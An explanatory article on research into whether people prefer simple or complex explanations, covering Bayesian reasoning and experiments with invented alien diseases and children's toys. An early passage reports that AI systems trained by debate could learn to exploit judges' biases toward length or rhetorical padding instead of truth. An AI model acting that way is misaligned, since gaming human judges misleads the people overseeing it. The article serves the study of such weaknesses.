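# Do people prefer simple or complex explanations?

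## What makes an explanation simple, and when the simpler one is likelier

An explanation is an account of why something is so, or why it happened. Philosophers call the thing being explained the explanandum. People can usually think of more than one explanation for the same explanandum, and one of the oldest rules for choosing is to take the simplest. The rule is named after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher who warned against assuming more entities than necessary. Isaac Newton later included a version for causes in the *Principia*, which was to admit no more causes than are both true and sufficient to explain what appears. Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary people reason this way, with mixed results. People who choose between causes tend to prefer one cause to two, but people who grade written explanations often rate those with more causes and more detail higher.

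Whether people favour simple or complex explanations matters most when they cannot check the facts. A juror, or a patient with two conflicting medical opinions, may have to choose between a short answer and a long one, knowing only one is true and with little else to go on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes deliberately putting judges in that position to train AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but if judges favour short or long answers regardless of truth, the systems will learn to supply the favoured length instead. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that padding and three other rhetorical devices, analysed together, moved human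 verdicts toward whichever side used them.

### Senses of simplicity

Experimenters usually measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, does so because Newton's rule is about causes, causes are easy to count, and plenty of evidence shows that people attend to them when explaining things. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, call this measure node simplicity, after diagrams in which each cause is a node. They give the example of Chris, who is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms with one cause, whereas explaining them by insomnia and a poor appetite would take two.

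They contrast this with root simplicity, which counts only the causes that the explanation itself does not explain. Suppose Billy has similar symptoms but certainly does not have chronic fatigue syndrome. Depression may have caused both his insomnia and his loss of appetite, or the two may have arisen separately, without depression. The account without depression is simpler by node simplicity, with two causes rather than three, but the account with depression is simpler by root simplicity because it leaves only the depression unexplained, while the other leaves two causes unexplained. The measures also differ when explaining a heart attack. Heart disease alone is one cause, and heart disease brought about by metabolic syndrome is two, but each explanation has only one unexplained cause, so root simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

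Pacer and Lombrozo connect the root count to the philosopher Michael Friedman's view that science increases understanding by reducing the number of phenomena people have to accept as given. Adding a mechanism, meaning the steps by which a cause produces its effect, adds nodes to the diagram but need not add any roots. So a long account of how one broken valve shut down a factory can be complex by the node count and as simple as possible by the root count.

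Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, distinguish parsimony, which reflects how many elements or principles an explanation requires, from concision, which can be measured by counting the words it takes to communicate. An explanation can easily have one without the other. The single word "sabotage" may stand for a dozen people and months of preparation, while an accident report can spend forty pages on one cracked bolt. Computer scientists have a stricter notion of length in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would generate a given object. It suits a task like guessing the next letter after "banan", but as Pacer and Lombrozo point out, many situations that people reason about do not fit easily into a string of characters. It also concerns only the shortest possible description, which stays the same however much a writer pads the text.

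Explanations can also differ in detail and wording, regardless of their length or how many causes they cite. Two texts of equal length can cite the same cause, but one may add the hour, the weather and the pilot's name while the other only repeats the cause in different words. A text about one cause can also be harder to read than a text about five. So a judge who calls an answer "simpler" could mean several different things, and an experimenter who lengthens an explanation will often change more than its length.

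### Satisfying, likely, well written

Lombrozo asked her participants which explanation was the most satisfying. She chose that word to make clear that she wanted a subjective judgement, and avoided "most likely" because it might prejudge which criterion people should apply. But people who find one cause more satisfying than two have not made a claim about probability, so their answers alone cannot show that they misjudged it.

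The opposite difficulty arises when the more satisfying explanation is also the more probable one. Lombrozo illustrates this with an example from earlier experiments by Read and Marcus-Newhall. Cheryl is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms, but she may instead have mononucleosis, have stopped exercising and have caught a virus. If the four conditions are about equally common, the three together cannot be more probable than pregnancy, and pregnancy could be a good deal rarer than each of the others and still be more probable than all three together. Someone who chooses pregnancy may prefer simple explanations, or may just have a rough sense of the probabilities.

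A quality rating, where a participant scores how good an explanation is, is different again because it can reflect how clear the text is, how complete it seems, and whether the writer sounds competent. A reader can give a high mark to an explanation she believes is false. Debate judges may have to make several of these judgments at once. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing", so the judge must assess both truth and usefulness, and a longer answer has more room to be useful.

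### Prior, likelihood and posterior

We need three terms from probability theory to say when the simpler explanation is likelier. The prior probability of an explanation is how probable it is before we consider the evidence. The likelihood, or fit, is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. The posterior probability is how probable the explanation is after we consider the evidence. In ordinary speech, "likelihood" can mean any of these, which causes confusion because an explanation can have a perfect likelihood in the technical sense and still be almost certainly false. For example, a meteorite strike would fit a hole in the roof very well, but meteorites very rarely hit roofs.

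Bayes' theorem connects the quantities. For two rival explanations it gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, work this through for a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both failed. Suppose that each of these failures has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and that they are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less probable. The landing-system explanation then has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The other explanation needs both failures, and 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is 1 in 1,000,000. The prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the single cause. Suppose also that either explanation, if true, would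 have made a crash certain. The crash then does nothing to separate them, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds are

1,000 × 1 = 1,000

Now add black smoke, which came out of the engine before the crash. A failed engine accounts for the smoke and a failed landing system does not. Johnson and colleagues suppose that the crash and the smoke together would have a probability of only 1 in 10,000 if the landing system had failed, and a probability of 1 if the wings and engine had. The odds for the single cause become

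1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

which is 10 to 1 for the pair. If these were the only candidates, the posterior probability of the landing-system explanation would have dropped from 99.9% to about 9%. The prior odds have not moved at all: the double failure is as rare as it was before. The smoke simply counts for more than the rarity. In this example the turning point comes when the evidence has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the single cause, and anything below that favours the pair.

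The calculation compares only the explanations being considered. A bomb might be likelier than both the landing system and the double failure without changing the odds between those two. Similarly, comparing two answers this way can show a person which is likelier, but not whether either is probably true, unless she knows from the start that one of them is.

### When fewer causes means more probable

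The single cause started out 1,000 times likelier because the causes were independent and had similar base rates. A base rate is how common a cause is in the population before anyone sees evidence about the case. The single cause stayed that much likelier only if both explanations fitted the evidence equally well. In real cases, any of these three conditions can fail.

Causes are not independent when one brings on another. If a disintegrating engine damaged the wings one time in ten, the double failure would have a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, and the single failure would start out 10 times as likely, rather than 1,000 times. Billy's case has the same structure. Insomnia and loss of appetite may rarely coincide by chance but still occur together quite often in people with depression. This gives some reason to expect the root count to track probability better than the node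 count, since each unexplained cause multiplies the total by its own small probability, while a cause that follows reliably from another lowers it only slightly. But the explanation with depression can be more probable only because its rival denies the depression. If the rival merely left depression unmentioned, it would be at least as probable, because every patient with insomnia, a poor appetite and depression also has insomnia and a poor appetite.

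Unequal base rates alone can reverse the result. Pacer and Lombrozo imagine that Chris belongs to a population of "particularly sleepless and sated people". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 person in 1,000 there has chronic fatigue syndrome, 1 in 10 has insomnia and 1 in 20 has a poor appetite. If insomnia and poor appetite are independent, 1 person in 200 has both, five times as many as have chronic fatigue syndrome.

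Equal base rates do not make the simpler explanation likelier if those rates are high enough. Lombrozo notes in a footnote that one disease is more probable than two only when the chance of contracting each is below one half. This holds when comparing a patient who has only one particular disease with a patient who has only the other two. If each disease has probability p, the first case has probability p(1 − p)² and the second p²(1 − p), so the odds in favor of the single disease are (1 − p)/p. If p is 1 in 1,000, the odds are 999 to 1, and if p is one half, they are 1 to 1. Few diseases have a base rate near one half, but many everyday background conditions do.

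Equal fit is probably the condition that most often fails to hold. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache. A cold is common, but few people with a cold have both symptoms. Allergies and a stomach virus rarely occur together, but many people who have both would sneeze and have a stomach ache. *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis*, a case report from emergency medicine, describes a patient whose vomiting of blood, chest pain and difficulty breathing suggested Boerhaave syndrome, a rupture of the gullet. Further examination instead found a collapsed lung, acute pancreatitis and bleeding in the upper gut together. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and doctors still have good reason to look for a single diagnosis first.

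When an effect needs several causes acting together, an explanation that names only one hardly fits. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, a short commentary on two sets of experiments, uses the example of thriving plants, which need good soil, sun and water. Good soil is common enough to give "it had good soil" a reasonable prior probability, but the explanation fits poorly because even in good soil the plant would have died without water. The commentary also notes that the popular wording of Ockham's rule opens with "all other things being equal", which people who cite the rule tend to forget.

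Extra causes don't always improve the fit. Deterministic causes always produce their effects, so if one such cause accounts for all the symptoms and two others together account for the same symptoms, both explanations fit perfectly and differ only in their priors. Stochastic causes produce their effects only some of the time, and each one added is another that may fail to act. Johnson and colleagues calculate the effect for a patient with three symptoms, taking "sometimes" to mean 90% of the time. One disease that produces all the symptoms gives the evidence a likelihood of 0.9. The likelihood falls to 0.81 for two diseases that share the symptoms and 0.729 for three diseases with one symptom each, so the single disease has the best fit as well as the highest prior.

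Lombrozo notes that complex hypotheses can fit the observed data very closely because they also fit its random quirks, and then do badly on new data. Statisticians guard against this with measures that penalize complexity. Likewise, an explanation deserves less credit for fitting the facts if it could have been adjusted to fit almost any others.

### Explanatory values as parts of the calculation

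People praise explanations for qualities other than probability, such as accounting for every detail, tying things together and being simple. Wojtowicz and DeDeo propose that these qualities are parts of the Bayesian calculation. They take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the crash example, counting in powers of ten, the single cause starts at +3. Subtracting 4 for the smoke gives −1, or odds of 10 to 1 against the single cause, as before.

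They then split the total into terms. Descriptiveness is how well the explanation predicts each fact by itself, summed over the facts. Co-explanation is how much better it predicts all the facts together than it would if they occurred independently. For example, an illness might produce a fever in half of its victims and a rash in half. If fever and rash occur independently, a patient has both with probability 1/4. If they always occur together, the probability is 1/2. Descriptiveness is the same in both cases, so the doubling comes from co-explanation. The two terms add up to the logarithm of the likelihood.

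The prior covers the rest, including how plausible an explanation is in context and the values that someone can assess before seeing any data. These values include power, which is how much descriptiveness we would expect from an explanation if it were true, and unification, which is how much co-explanation we would expect. Simplicity also belongs here, because complexity lowers an explanation's prior, though a good enough fit can make up for this.

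The framework does not settle how large the deduction should be or what it should be for. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that the right measure of simplicity depends on context, and they count concision as one of the candidates. Penalizing an explanation for its assumptions makes sense because each one has to be true, but it seems a mistake to extend this probabilistic argument for few causes to short texts. An answer that makes ten independent claims is less likely to be right in all of them than an answer that makes two, but a judge normally wants to know whether the main claim is right, and the other nine may be evidence for it. An answer can also be short because it leaves out whatever does not fit.

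Their paper is an opinion article that offers the scheme as a way to interpret other researchers' experiments, so it does not establish that people add up these terms in their heads. The article also lists reasons for liking simple explanations that are unrelated to truth: they are easier to remember and teach, and some people find them elegant.

The scheme helps explain how conspiracy theories can look very simple and very complicated at once. Wojtowicz and DeDeo separate the number of hidden causes in an explanation from the degree to which it connects the visible facts. A theory with few hidden causes may still leave the facts in unrelated groups, while conspiracy theories typically have a great many hidden causes and connect everything to everything else. They do well on descriptiveness, because they account for odd facts that the official account makes improbable, and on co-explanation,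 because they trace seemingly unrelated events to the same secret meetings. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think believers go wrong by letting these strengths outweigh simplicity and the background reasons for trusting institutions. They add that some conspiracies have turned out to be real.

A conspiracy theory initially names one cause, a group of people who planned everything. A judge who hears only that claim would find it simple by either count of causes. The node count becomes large once someone asks about the evidence against the theory and the cover-up that has kept the plot hidden. The root count depends on whether the plot itself explains why everyone involved has kept quiet, or whether each person's silence is a separate assumption.

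## Choosing between one cause and two when the odds are given

Read and Marcus-Newhall's 1993 experiment about Cheryl, the tired woman who may be pregnant, tested a theory by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who expected people to prefer explanations with fewer propositions. Participants rated pregnancy significantly higher than the combination of mononucleosis, no exercise and a virus, both on how good the explanation was and on how probable it was.

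Probability alone could explain these ratings. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked how probable each condition was by itself, and Lombrozo reports that the product of the three probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause in every scenario. Multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent, which is doubtful here because mononucleosis is itself a viral illness and tired people stop exercising. The three together were probably more likely than the product suggests, by an unknown amount.

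In a 1994 master's thesis, Lagnado tested whether people care about simplicity itself by telling them the odds. Participants read about a patient with two symptoms and compared one disease that can cause both with a pair of diseases that can each cause one. Lagnado told them the probability of having the single disease and the probability of having both of the others. Most preferred the more probable explanation, and when the probabilities were equal, they found the explanations equally good.

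However, Lagnado's participants were 20 computer science graduate students, and each saw all three versions of the problem. Because only the probabilities changed between versions, they could have guessed what the experiment was about, and computer scientists are better able than most people to act on that guess. Lagnado acknowledged this limitation. He also told participants the probability of the two diseases occurring together, which is rarely available in real cases.

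### A doctor on planet Zorg

Lombrozo adapted the task for larger groups of people who each saw only one version. The participant plays a doctor on planet Zorg, which has 750 aliens. One of them, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels and never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots and never sore minttels. Participants are told that there are no other known causes, then choose the most satisfying explanation from a list of each disease alone and each pair. Because minttels are invented, participants have no prior reason to expect that sore minttels and purple spots usually share a cause.

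In the first experiment, one group of students saw no numbers, and 96% of them chose Tritchet's syndrome over the pair of diseases. Another group chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, one found in 50 aliens and the other in 73, and 92% chose the more common one. When asked why, 39% of those who chose Tritchet's said one disease was more likely than two, another 39% said one was enough to explain everything, and 17% mentioned simplicity. If the three diseases are about equally common, the people who appealed to probability were right, so this result has the same weakness as the one about Cheryl.

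The second experiment added the base rates. Lombrozo divided 144 students among eight sets of numbers, 18 to a set. In one set, 50 of the 750 aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, 225 (30%) have Morad's disease and 210 (28%) have a Humel infection. If Morad's and Humel are independent, 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% of aliens, or 63, have both. The odds of Tritchet's against the pair are then 50 to 63, or about 4:5, slightly in favour of the pair. The questionnaire did not give the figure of 63, so participants had to calculate it or rely on intuition.

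Overall, 71% chose the single disease. The table gives the results for five of the eight sets. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the base rates, and the fourth shows how many people would choose the single disease if the group's choices matched the odds exactly.

| Odds, single disease to pair | Aliens with the single disease | Aliens expected to have both others | Share choosing the single disease if choices matched the odds | Share who chose it |
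|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 50 | 56 | 47% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 50 | 73 | 40% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 50 | 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 50 | 504 | 9% | 39% |

The students did respond to the base rates. The share choosing one disease fell from 94% to 39%, but much later than the odds did.

Poor arithmetic explains little of this. On the last page, 69% of the students solved a problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair. A better objection is that participants may not have thought the diseases were independent. If having Morad's protects an alien from Humel infections, the pair is rarer than the product of the two probabilities, and choosing the single disease is reasonable. When Lombrozo asked 20 other students whether having one disease makes a second more or less likely, they split evenly. But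 when Lombrozo and Rutstein asked about two diseases "with similar symptoms" (*Simplicity in Explanation*, 2004), 80% of respondents said that having one makes the other less likely.

To test whether the assumption mattered, they replaced the diseases with books. Treda now knows two facts, and has read either one book containing both or two books containing one each. People make the opposite assumption about books, with 80% thinking that someone who has read one is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. If such assumptions drove the choices, fewer people should have chosen the single cause with books than with diseases, but 11 out of 24 chose it in each version. A moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of 24, but these results don't support the objection.

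The odds also depend on what "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" means. Lombrozo takes it to leave open whether Treda has the other diseases too, and she computes the odds accordingly. On a stricter reading, it means that Treda has only Tritchet's. In the 1:10 set, more than 80% of aliens have Morad's and more than 80% have Humel, so few have neither, and the odds on the strict reading are roughly 1:290. A participant who ignored the diseases an explanation leaves out would miss this difference. Lombrozo's reading is more cautious for her purposes because it makes the single disease less improbable relative to the pair. It also allows both answers to be true. In the 1:10 set, about two thirds of the aliens with Tritchet's would have the other two diseases as well, so choosing Tritchet's was a much less probable claim about Treda but not exactly a mistake.

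### Where the factor of four comes from

Lombrozo summarised the eight results with a logistic regression, which relates the odds that people chose the single disease to the odds that it was the true explanation. In logarithms, the relation is

ln(share choosing one ÷ share choosing two) = constant + slope × ln(odds of one to two)

A group whose choices matched the odds would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 would mean people gave the base rates too little weight. A constant above 0 would mean they leaned towards the single disease by the same amount in every condition, as though they started with a prior in its favour and then updated correctly.

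The constant had a magnitude of 1.306, and the slope was 0.795. The exponential of 1.306 is 3.7 (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), which is Lombrozo's "factor of about 4". Odds of 3.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3.7/4.7, or 79%, so at even odds about four people in five would choose the single disease. When the odds were 1:2 against the single disease, the group chose roughly as an unbiased group would at 2:1 in favour of it. Seventeen of the 144 students seem to have misunderstood the question, for example by taking "never causes purple spots" to mean that an alien with Morad's cannot have purple spots. Excluding them lowers the 79% to 76%.

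The coefficients also imply the odds at which the group would split evenly, though Lombrozo does not report them. The logarithm of those odds is −1.306/0.795, or −1.64, so the odds are 0.19, or about 1:5. The pair therefore has to be about five times as probable as the single disease before half the group prefers it.

Lombrozo concludes that people weigh the base rates properly and that the bias lies in the prior, because the slope is not reliably different from 1. However, the slope's standard error is 0.217, so the data are compatible with any slope between about 0.4 and 1.2, and a slope of 0.4 would mean that people seriously underweight the base rates. The regression also can't separate belief from preference, because the constant would rise both if people thought single causes were four times as likely to be true and if they merely liked them more by a fixed amount. Lombrozo needs other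 evidence to distinguish the two, such as the reasons people gave. About half of the students appealed to probability, and this proportion stayed the same whatever the base rates. Some of them used probability to defend the less probable explanation.

The factor of four describes the group and may not describe any individual student. Each student made one choice about one set of numbers, so the experiment cannot show where any of them would have switched. The 39% who chose one cause at 1:10 might all have been people who ignore base rates and always choose one cause. Or everybody might switch at some ratio, some at 1:2 and others past 1:10. Or each student might have had a slight preference and then more or less guessed. Asking the same person about many sets of numbers would help to settle this, but Lagnado's experiment shows that people who see the numbers change soon work out that the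 numbers are what matters.

### Learning the odds from cases

Printing the odds as numbers can lead people to treat the question as a maths problem, so Lombrozo used examples instead in her third experiment. Students saw 75 aliens spread over ten screens, each shown for two seconds. A sign such as a red dot on the forehead marked the aliens with one of the diseases. The students then saw 75 aliens for each of the other two diseases. Because each disease was tested in a separate block, they did not learn how often the diseases occurred together. The experiment had 108 students and used four sets of odds.

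Participants again chose the single disease more often than the odds justified (63% overall and 41% at 1:10), but the preference was weaker than before. The constant was 0.77, which implies a prior of 68% and a factor of about two. The slope was 0.62, which means participants slightly underweighted the frequencies. At 9:10, only 59% chose the single disease, compared with 89% of those who had read the numbers. The factor of four is therefore specific to one questionnaire, and presenting the same information in a different format halved it.

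After choosing, the students estimated how common each disease was. The single disease always affected about 7% of the aliens. When the odds were 1:2, students who had chosen the pair estimated on average that the single disease affected 8%, and students who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. At 1:10, the averages were 10% and 29%, though estimates among those who chose the single disease varied so much that this difference was not reliable by itself. The two groups did not differ in their estimates of the other diseases, or in any estimates at 15:1 or 9:10.

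An error of that size is sometimes large enough to justify choosing the single disease. At 1:2, about 13% of aliens would have both of the other diseases, so anyone who really believed that 19% had the single disease was right to prefer it. At 1:10, about 67% would have both, so an estimate of 29% for the single disease is far too low to justify choosing it.

Lombrozo argues that the students' choice of explanation distorted their memory, rather than the reverse, because students who were bad at counting would have made errors in every condition and about every disease. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because every student chose an explanation before estimating.

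### Stating how often two diseases occur together

In the final experiment, Lombrozo supplied the figure that earlier participants had to work out themselves. Using the 2:3 set, she told one group that about 73 aliens had both diseases in the pair, so they could compare that number directly with the 50 who had the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the second experiment.

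The extra numbers might have worked only by hinting that the experimenter wanted an answer about probability. To check, Lombrozo gave a second group the original numbers but asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. That wording should hint at probability at least as strongly, yet 46% still chose the single disease. This was reliably higher than the 17% among people given the extra numbers, and not reliably lower than the 61% among those given the original numbers and asked for the most satisfying explanation. She infers that people rely on simplicity when they are unsure of the joint probability, and no longer need to once they are told it.

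The 17% is convincing. The 46% is harder to interpret, because it came from about 24 people and the 61% from 18. The 46% is also close to the 40% expected from a group that matched its choices to odds of 2:3. By the standard Lombrozo applied to her second experiment, the people who had to pick the most likely explanation therefore showed little or no bias towards one cause. The experiment is too small to show whether the wording made the difference. In this group, those who chose the single disease were also more likely to have failed the maths problem, so some of them may have chosen it simply because they failed to multiply.

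If people had matched their choices to the odds, they would have chosen the single disease 40% of the time here too, rather than 17%. When the comparison was easy, most people correctly picked the larger number. People therefore don't always match, and a regression that treats matching as unbiased may misjudge how biased they are.

Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, also stated the joint probability, and asked directly how probable each explanation was. Their 221 students at Nagoya University played a physician who learns, for example, that about 30% of people have a certain disease, that it produces two symptoms, and that the patient has both symptoms. Each student rated four such explanations from 0 to 100%, some with one disease and some with two. For explanations with two diseases, the stated percentage was for having both.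 The number of causes did not reliably affect the ratings in any of three versions. The ratings depended heavily on scope, meaning how many effects the causes predict and whether the physician had observed them.

This agrees with Lagnado's result and with the 17%. Lagnado's students compared two explanations directly, while these participants rated one at a time, so the agreement does not depend on forcing a choice. But in a second experiment, Shimojo and colleagues gave instructions about the structure of the explanations, and both features then had more influence on probability estimates, especially simplicity. The instructions may have helped participants notice something they would otherwise have overlooked, but they may also have suggested what to respond to.

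### Children and coloured chips

Four-year-olds can't work with percentages, so Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle*, built a toy with a bulb and a fan. Putting a red chip in the toy's bin seemed to light the bulb, a green chip seemed to start the fan, and a blue chip seemed to do both, but the experimenter was working a hidden switch. The child helped count chips into a container. The experimenter then poured them into a bag and knocked it over beside the bin, and the bulb and fan came on together. She said that one or two chips had probably fallen into the bin and asked the child which ones.

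The number of chips of each colour set the odds. With one blue chip, three red and three green, a blue chip was as likely as a red and a green together. With one blue chip, 18 red and 18 green, the pair was six times as likely as the blue chip. Sixty-four children, most of them four or five years old, gave usable answers, 16 in each of four conditions. At even odds, 8 named the blue chip and only 1 named a red and a green. When the pair was six times as likely, 5 named the blue chip and 10 named the pair. Like the students on Zorg, the children favoured one cause at even odds but shifted towards two as two became more likely.

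The comparison of 8 with 1 leaves out the seven children who gave other answers, such as a blue chip and a red one. That answer includes an unnecessary chip, so by node count it is as complex as red and green. In all, half the children at even odds did not give the simplest explanation. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the blue chip may attract children because it has two effects and so seems more important. Adding a red chip to the blue one is more consistent with that suggestion than with a dislike of extra causes.

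A second experiment addressed other doubts about the first. In the first, red chips went with a red bulb and green chips with a green fan, so children could have been matching colours. The 1:6 condition also had many more chips than the even one, which might have made "two chips" come to mind more easily. Bonawitz and Lombrozo used new colours and put 37 chips in each condition. They had a mechanical claw take the chips, after showing the children that it picked up one or two equally often. At even odds, 10 of 20 children named the single chip and 5 the pair, compared with 6 and 13 at 1:6. When the same children got a second problem with different odds, more than half repeated their first answer.

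How well children use the odds seems to depend on the task. In *Simplicity and Probability in Children's Causal Explanations* (Bonawitz and Lombrozo, 2007), 24 six-year-olds heard stories about missing muffins, seeds and sick aliens. When the choice was between one cause and two, 79% of the children chose one, and they did so just as often when the pair was twice as probable. Even when the choice was between two single causes, one twice as common as the other, only 63% chose the more common one, which was not reliably better than guessing.

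Adults also did the first chip task and showed no preference for the single cause. Only 6 of 16 chose the blue chip, the single cause, at even odds and 1 of 16 at 1:6. Across all four conditions, 12 of 64 chose it. Bonawitz and Lombrozo think the adults could work out the probabilities from the chips in front of them and so didn't need to rely on simplicity, which fits Lombrozo's fourth experiment. But the question had also changed, because the adults were asked what fell into the toy rather than which explanation was satisfying.

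### Which causes people count

All these experiments compare one unexplained cause with two, so people who choose the single disease may prefer fewer causes (node simplicity) or fewer unexplained causes (root simplicity). Pacer and Lombrozo separated the two by designing alien diseases for which the explanation with fewer causes had more unexplained ones.

In the diamond structure, the symptoms appear only when an alien has both Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease. An alien can develop these separately, or can first get Hummel's disease, which may then cause both. The choice is the same as in Billy's case: either Hummel's caused the other two diseases, or Treda does not have Hummel's and developed them independently. In the chain structure, which resembles the heart attack example, Tritchet's alone causes the symptoms, and the question is whether Hummel's caused Tritchet's. Someone who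 wants few unexplained causes should include Hummel's in the diamond and have no preference in the chain. Someone who wants as few causes as possible should leave out Hummel's in both.

People did not do that. In the diamond, 83% chose the explanation with Hummel's, and in the chain about half (44%) did. This first experiment had only 36 usable participants and gave no frequencies, so participants could have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together by chance. In the second experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo showed 291 people a sample of 120 aliens, ten at a time, with coloured boxes marking which diseases each alien had, so participants could see how often each combination occurred if they paid attention.

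In the chain, choices followed these frequencies, with no lean either way. In the diamond, people favoured the explanation with Hummel's as if they had given it a prior of 69%, close to the 68% for Lombrozo's students who had also learned frequencies from examples. When the sample contained twice as many aliens with the two diseases but no Hummel's, 69% of people chose Hummel's, although only 33% would have done so if choices had matched the frequencies. So seeing how often diseases occur together does not remove the preference, although reading a stated number did. Perhaps people do not trust an impression from a few seconds of coloured boxes enough to base their choice on it.

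The lean varied across conditions, whereas a prior alone should have produced the same lean in each. When the sample favoured the explanation with Hummel's, people chose it about as often as matching predicts. They chose it more often than that only when the evidence was neutral or went against it.

Pacer and Lombrozo also tested directly whether choosing an explanation distorts memory. They asked 168 people to explain Treda's symptoms and recall the frequencies, in one order or the other. When the evidence did not favour Hummel's, people who chose it misremembered the sample as more favourable to it, and more so if they had explained first. Explaining first shifted the remembered difference between the two groups of aliens by about 27 more aliens at even odds, and 13 more when the evidence ran three to one against Hummel's. When the frequencies did favour Hummel's, the order made no difference.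 These results are better evidence than Lombrozo had in 2007 that committing to an explanation can alter what people remember.

They explain the preference by saying that a root cause is useful to know about. If Hummel's reliably causes two other diseases, a doctor who finds it can predict both, and one who cures it in time can prevent both. If so, the preference should weaken when Hummel's is a less reliable cause, and a fourth experiment found that it did. The explanation with Hummel's was always half as likely as the alternative, given the sample, but in one condition Hummel's had caused both other diseases in 18 of 19 aliens and in another in only 18 of 39. People chose the explanation with Hummel's more often when Hummel's was a more reliable cause. Even when it was least reliable, 53% chose that explanation, well above the 33% that would match the odds.

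Hardly any of these participants mentioned simplicity when explaining their choice. In the second experiment 25 did, and 22 of them had chosen the explanation without Hummel's. So people who call an explanation simple seem to be counting all its causes, while the choices of the whole group depend on how many causes are left unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo accept that root simplicity may not be what people mean by "simple".

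These results come from careful readers, because Pacer and Lombrozo excluded volunteers who failed the comprehension checks. Between 43% and 57% of the online volunteers passed in each experiment. The main findings didn't change when Pacer and Lombrozo used looser criteria and included some of the others, but people who skim could well choose differently.

### Small groups, invented diseases and a question about satisfaction

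In the most quoted result from the Zorg experiments, 7 of 18 students (39%) chose one disease when two were ten times as probable. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 20% to 61%. Adding the 11 of 27 students from the third experiment gives 40%, with an interval from about 27% to 55%. It is safe to say that a substantial minority of students at a selective university will choose a single cause even when two causes are much more probable. It is much less certain whether their preference amounts to multiplying the odds of a single cause by two or by six.

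Inventing the diseases usefully removes prior knowledge, but it also removes most of what makes real explanations hard to judge. Lombrozo's aliens always get the symptoms their diseases cause, so a second cause can never make an explanation fit better. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, when causes work only some of the time, adding more can raise the probability of the effect and so strengthen an explanation. The options on Zorg also differ only by a disease name or two. Participants didn't have to read a longer text or follow a mechanism to choose the pair, so these experiments fairly test how people respond to the number of causes but don't test how they respond to length.

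The participants also chose explanations from a list. Lombrozo suspects that simplicity has more influence when people come up with their own explanations, because someone who thinks of one sufficient cause may never consider combinations. If so, her experiments underestimate the preference for simple explanations.

Asking which explanation is most satisfying may overstate the preference. Among adults, the clear signs of a preference beyond what the odds justify come from experiments that asked this question. Adults who had to say what fell into the toy showed none, and the students who had to name the most likely explanation showed little if any. The Nagoya students who estimated probabilities showed no clear preference until they received instructions. The wording may not explain the difference, though, since the adults with the toy could see the chips and the Nagoya students knew the joint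 probability. Testing this would require asking large groups both questions about the same odds and leaving them to work out the joint probability, which no experiment here does. The evidence for a preference is thinnest when people have to say which account is true, as a juror or a debate judge does.

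## Experiments on why people favour fewer causes

Experiments with invented diseases show roughly how strongly people favour a single cause, but they give little evidence of why. Psychologists have proposed three main reasons. People may take a small number of causes as a sign that an explanation is probable. They may overlook what an explanation implies about absent causes. Or they may like to do things in as few steps as possible, and judge explanations the same way.

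### A sign of probability

A doctor who does not know how common two diseases are can still count how many diseases each explanation involves. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, distinguish three ways this count could influence her. She could use it to estimate the prior and the likelihood, then combine them using Bayes' theorem. She could use it to guess the posterior directly. Or she could prefer the simpler explanation for reasons unrelated to probability, for example because it is easier to understand or remember.

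Researchers gave 233 American adults versions of Lombrozo's alien-disease task without saying how common the diseases were. Some participants rated how probable each explanation was, from 0 to 100, and others rated how satisfying it was. Everyone then estimated the priors and likelihoods. If the number of causes affects the ratings only through those estimates, it should make no further difference once a regression controls for them.

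The number of causes affected participants' estimates. On average, they put the chance that a random alien has the single disease at 33%, and the chance that it has both of the other diseases at 23%. They put the chance of the symptoms at 81% given the single disease and 66% given the pair. But these estimates explained only part of the preference. Participants rated the single disease 36 points higher than the pair overall, and 27 points of that difference remained after the regression adjusted for both sets of estimates. The remaining difference was about the same for ratings of probability and satisfaction.

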